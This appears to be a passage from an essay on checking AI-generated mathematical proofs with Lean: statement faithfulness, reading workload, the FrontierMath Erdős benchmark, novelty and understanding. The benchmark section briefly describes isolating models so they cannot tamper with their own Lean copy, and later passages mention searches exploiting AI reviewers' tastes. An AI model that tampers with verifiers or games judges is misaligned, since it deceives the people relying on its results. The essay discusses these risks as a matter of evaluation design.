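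The answer also depends on the version of Lean. Two of the 26 Lean files on the Artificial Wasteland site no longer compiled under the newest release. After repairs, six kernels accepted all 26, which answered the last question as well as a machine can. But 13 statements on the site's pages were stronger than what the files prove. AI agents found these by reading the pages alongside the code, so the answer to the first question was still a judgement.

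Whoever proved the theorem is usually best placed to make that judgement. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor had little programming experience before he attended a course on Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), he estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that models had formalized his papers correctly. But Taylor already knew exactly what the theorems were supposed to mean. A reader of the OpenAI papers has to work that out from text written by a model, which may be unclear or wrong.

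In mid-November, people had not yet answered all four questions for many of the papers, because answering them takes time and the first requires an expert. Buzzard had no reason to expect that a paper would fail on any of them.

### How much there is to read

The Riemann hypothesis needs very little reading. It says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. Mathlib contains this statement:

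```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

`s.re` is the real part of the complex number s. The condition with n excludes the known zeros at negative even numbers. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined and Mathlib supplies a default value. The only substantial definition is `riemannZeta`, which people have already reviewed because it is in Mathlib.

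In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The first version had 17 million lines, and one posted five days later has 76,000. This made the proof more than 200 times shorter without changing the statement that people had to judge.

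OpenAI's October release included a weaker theorem, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the theorem's Lean statement takes nine lines. It also uses `riemannZeta`, and Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for "rigging".

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to state. Every such group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups, and a formal statement has to define all of them. Axiom's definitions take up about 5,600 lines in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files. A reviewer therefore has to find the definitions, about 2% of the imported lines, before reading them.

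According to Lean's documentation, the value of a check depends on trust in the people who wrote the imported libraries, including trust that they checked what their theorems mean. That trust is reasonable for Mathlib, but somebody still has to check what the theorems in an AI-generated library mean.

The proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture is even longer, at over 10,000 lines. The conjecture is roughly that, for a shape defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers, certain topological features always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomials. The definitions missing from Mathlib include the cycle class map, which assigns a topological feature to each smaller shape.

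Axiom's proof is some evidence that its definitions are right. The Hodge statement comes without a proof, but known special cases could help check its definitions. For instance, mathematicians long ago proved the case where the smaller shapes have one dimension less than the shape that contains them, and faithful definitions should allow a Lean proof of that case.

Suppose, for illustration, that a careful reader gets through 100 lines an hour.

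| What to read | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 | About a minute |
| Definitions behind the classification | 5,600 | 56 hours |
| Statement of the Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 | Over 100 hours |
| Shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 76,000 | 760 hours |
| Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 130,000 hours |

The last figure is about 65 years of full-time work. Even for the Hodge conjecture, judging the statement would take far less work than reading a proof of that size.

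The comparison is less favourable for modest results in areas that Mathlib doesn't cover. A ten-page argument about objects with no Lean definition could have a formal statement longer than the argument. An expert might then learn more, and sooner, by refereeing the paper. Length is also only a rough guide to the risk of error, since the two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong because it allowed zero.

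### The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark

A benchmark can have experts review its statements before any model attempts them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom selected from the 652 problems still open on his Erdős website. A model solves one by proving either the conjecture or its negation in Lean. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and no human help.

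Earlier benchmarks of open problems required an object, such as a graph or a formula, that a program could test. Most research problems require a proof of a general claim, so they don't fit this format. The tests are also unreliable. In July 2026 one of these benchmarks dropped two problems because its checking programs did not recognize correct solutions reliably enough. Its developers estimate that 10–40% of its problems have no solution of the required kind. With Lean, a false conjecture is still a fair task, because the model can prove the negation.

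Bloom chose problems for which any solution, if found by a person, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of his. Where a problem's original wording allowed several questions, he chose the one that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest.

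*Formal Conjectures* supplied 50 of the statements, and a model translated the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed one by one. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find how many colours the plane needs if points at distance 1 must have different colours. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark splits the problem into three conjectures to fit its format, one for each number. Proving one would settle all three, but disproving one would leave the other two open. OpenAI's release includes a paper titled *The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors*, whose result would refute the conjecture that the answer is 5 and leave 6 and 7 as possibilities.

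Comparator checks every submission against the trusted statement. The model works in one isolated container and comparator runs in another, and only the submission's source code passes between them, so a model gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean or Mathlib. The benchmark combines exact and judged parts:

| Part of the benchmark | Exact or judged |
|---|---|
| Which problems are hard and interesting | Judged by Bloom |
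| Which reading of an ambiguous problem to use | Judged by Bloom |
| Whether each Lean statement is faithful | Judged by Bloom and the contributors to *Formal Conjectures* |
| Whether a submission proves that statement | Exact |
| Whether it uses only the standard axioms | Exact |
| Whether the solution contains a new idea | Not scored |

In the first evaluation, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 (25%) as solved by 29 October. That total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, on any budget. Many of them came from a single OpenAI release in October, but solutions from outside the official runs don't count toward any model's score. The total therefore measures how quickly the problems are being solved, while the first evaluation measures what a model could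 do for $300.

The scores may underestimate the models' mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then use its whole budget formalizing standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. It also gets no credit for reducing a conjecture to another famous open problem, although mathematicians would value such a reduction.

### Novelty and importance

Lean will accept a proof that 1,000,001 is odd, and another that 1,000,003 is odd. A search that earned a point for every accepted proof could gain points this way forever, so it also needs a way to judge which theorems are worth proving. Research fitness therefore includes at least three things that Lean's kernel doesn't measure: whether a result is new, whether it matters, and whether it helps people understand something.

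FrontierMath Erdős deals with the first two by fixing its targets in advance. Since a model can't propose its own conjectures, it can't drift toward trivial ones or learn to propose ones whose importance a judge will overrate. But some selection remains. If Bloom overestimated the depth of a few problems, models will probably solve those first, so the solved problems are likely to be less deep on average than the whole list.

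An open problem has no published solution for a model to copy, as far as experts know, but solving it doesn't necessarily take a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by an overlooked small change to a known method. Bloom had earlier criticized the use of his whole website as a benchmark, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only standard techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance conjecture and problems 146 and 183, which had all been the subject of many papers.

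OpenAI's theorem about zeros of the zeta function illustrates how a result's importance can differ from its novelty. Leech and colleagues call its significance "unprecedented if true", because many other results depended on it, but they doubt its originality. The paper presents a new sieve but describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together. Six weeks later, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which also covered the related L-functions, made the theorem obsolete. The theorem's Lean proof is still valid. Later results can make a score for importance out of date at any time without changing an exact score for validity.

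Judges can rate the importance of many results, but their errors matter. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems on a list ranked by AI models. Rewarding a search for how high its results rank on such a list would encourage it to exploit the models' tastes, as other searches exploited model reviewers. Running Lean first would keep false theorems out of the ranking, but the models could still misjudge which theorems are important.

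Human referees in the second round of the First Proof project assessed novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations as well as validity. Each of the 39 submissions had two or three referees. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 papers would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reviews.

### Proofs that people don't understand

In September 2026, shortly before the release, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

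Counting solved problems as progress in mathematics is subject to Goodhart's law. The count was a tolerable measure when people found the proofs, because at least one person usually understood each one. A model can solve a problem without anyone understanding the solution, and Lean can confirm that the solution is correct without helping anyone understand it.

The set theorist Asaf Karagila describes such a case in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (2026). The partition principle says that if we divide a set into non-overlapping pieces, we can match each piece with a different element of the set. The axiom of choice gives such a matching by choosing an element from each piece, but the principle doesn't require the matched element to belong to the piece. OpenAI claims in a paper that the principle is weaker than the axiom of choice, and published a large amount of Lean code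 with it. Karagila had promised a bottle of whisky for a solution, but declined to send one after reading the paper. He found it "unclear, muddled", with odd lemmas and a reference to his own unpublished lecture notes for a fact that appears in published papers. He did not look at the Lean code, and none of these objections would affect whether Lean accepts the proof.

Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, instead values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Someone who uses a theorem in a calculation needs it to be true, whether or not they could follow the proof. On this view, a machine-checked proof is already worth having, and the speed of recent work makes far more of them possible. The Kepler proof needed about 500,000 lines and 20 work-years, while Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took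 11 days.

Some mathematicians who use Lean don't regard that speed as progress. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They expect Anthropic's code to have little lasting use. They also describe how the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of a sphere-packing theorem that another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, but found it easier to discard the code and write its own, still with help from AI.

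They think correctness mattered more for OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. The written version is mostly incomprehensible, so Lean is the main reason for confidence in the proof. The two opinions are consistent, because checking a proof in Lean is most useful when the result is in doubt and the proof is hard to read, as is the case for most of what an automated search produces.

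Avigad and colleagues nevertheless want formal proofs of nearly all of mathematics, as long as people can use them. They envision AI systems that write formal proofs as they work and constantly check them with Lean, which removes wrong reasoning early. This requires a large library with well-designed definitions, and they warn that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all".

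Taylor's experience suggests that checking can help people think. A paper of over 100 pages on partial differential equations typically has five or six parts that must fit together at the end. Taylor and his collaborators formalize parts as they go, and treat each one as a checkpoint from which they can take bigger risks. Taylor adds that people gain perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem by formalizing it slowly, to the standard of Mathlib.

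In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a Lean certificate is basically an appeal to authority. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis: a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Anyone who tries to picture a third point soon becomes convinced that there can't be one, and the attempt improves their mental picture of lines and circles. Lean can reject an argument with a gap, as a sceptic would, but it doesn't change the reader's intuition. The objection fairly describes what a certificate leaves out, but it is less convincing as a reason to distrust certificates, because mathematicians already rely on many published theorems whose proofs they have never read.

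Understanding the results also has practical value. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct applications of OpenAI's 372 results. But he has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all of them, they would use those ideas for other things, some of them practical. He notes that the alternative is to leave the understanding and the applications to AI models as well.

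A search could try to measure this value by how often later work uses a result. Avigad and colleagues come close to that standard. They say that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it, and they praise OpenAI's unit distance disproof partly because other mathematicians built on it. But this evidence usually arrives months or years after the search has selected which candidates to keep. Citation counts are also easy to inflate. Four other papers cite the theorem about zeros of the zeta function, but all four are from the same OpenAI release as the theorem.
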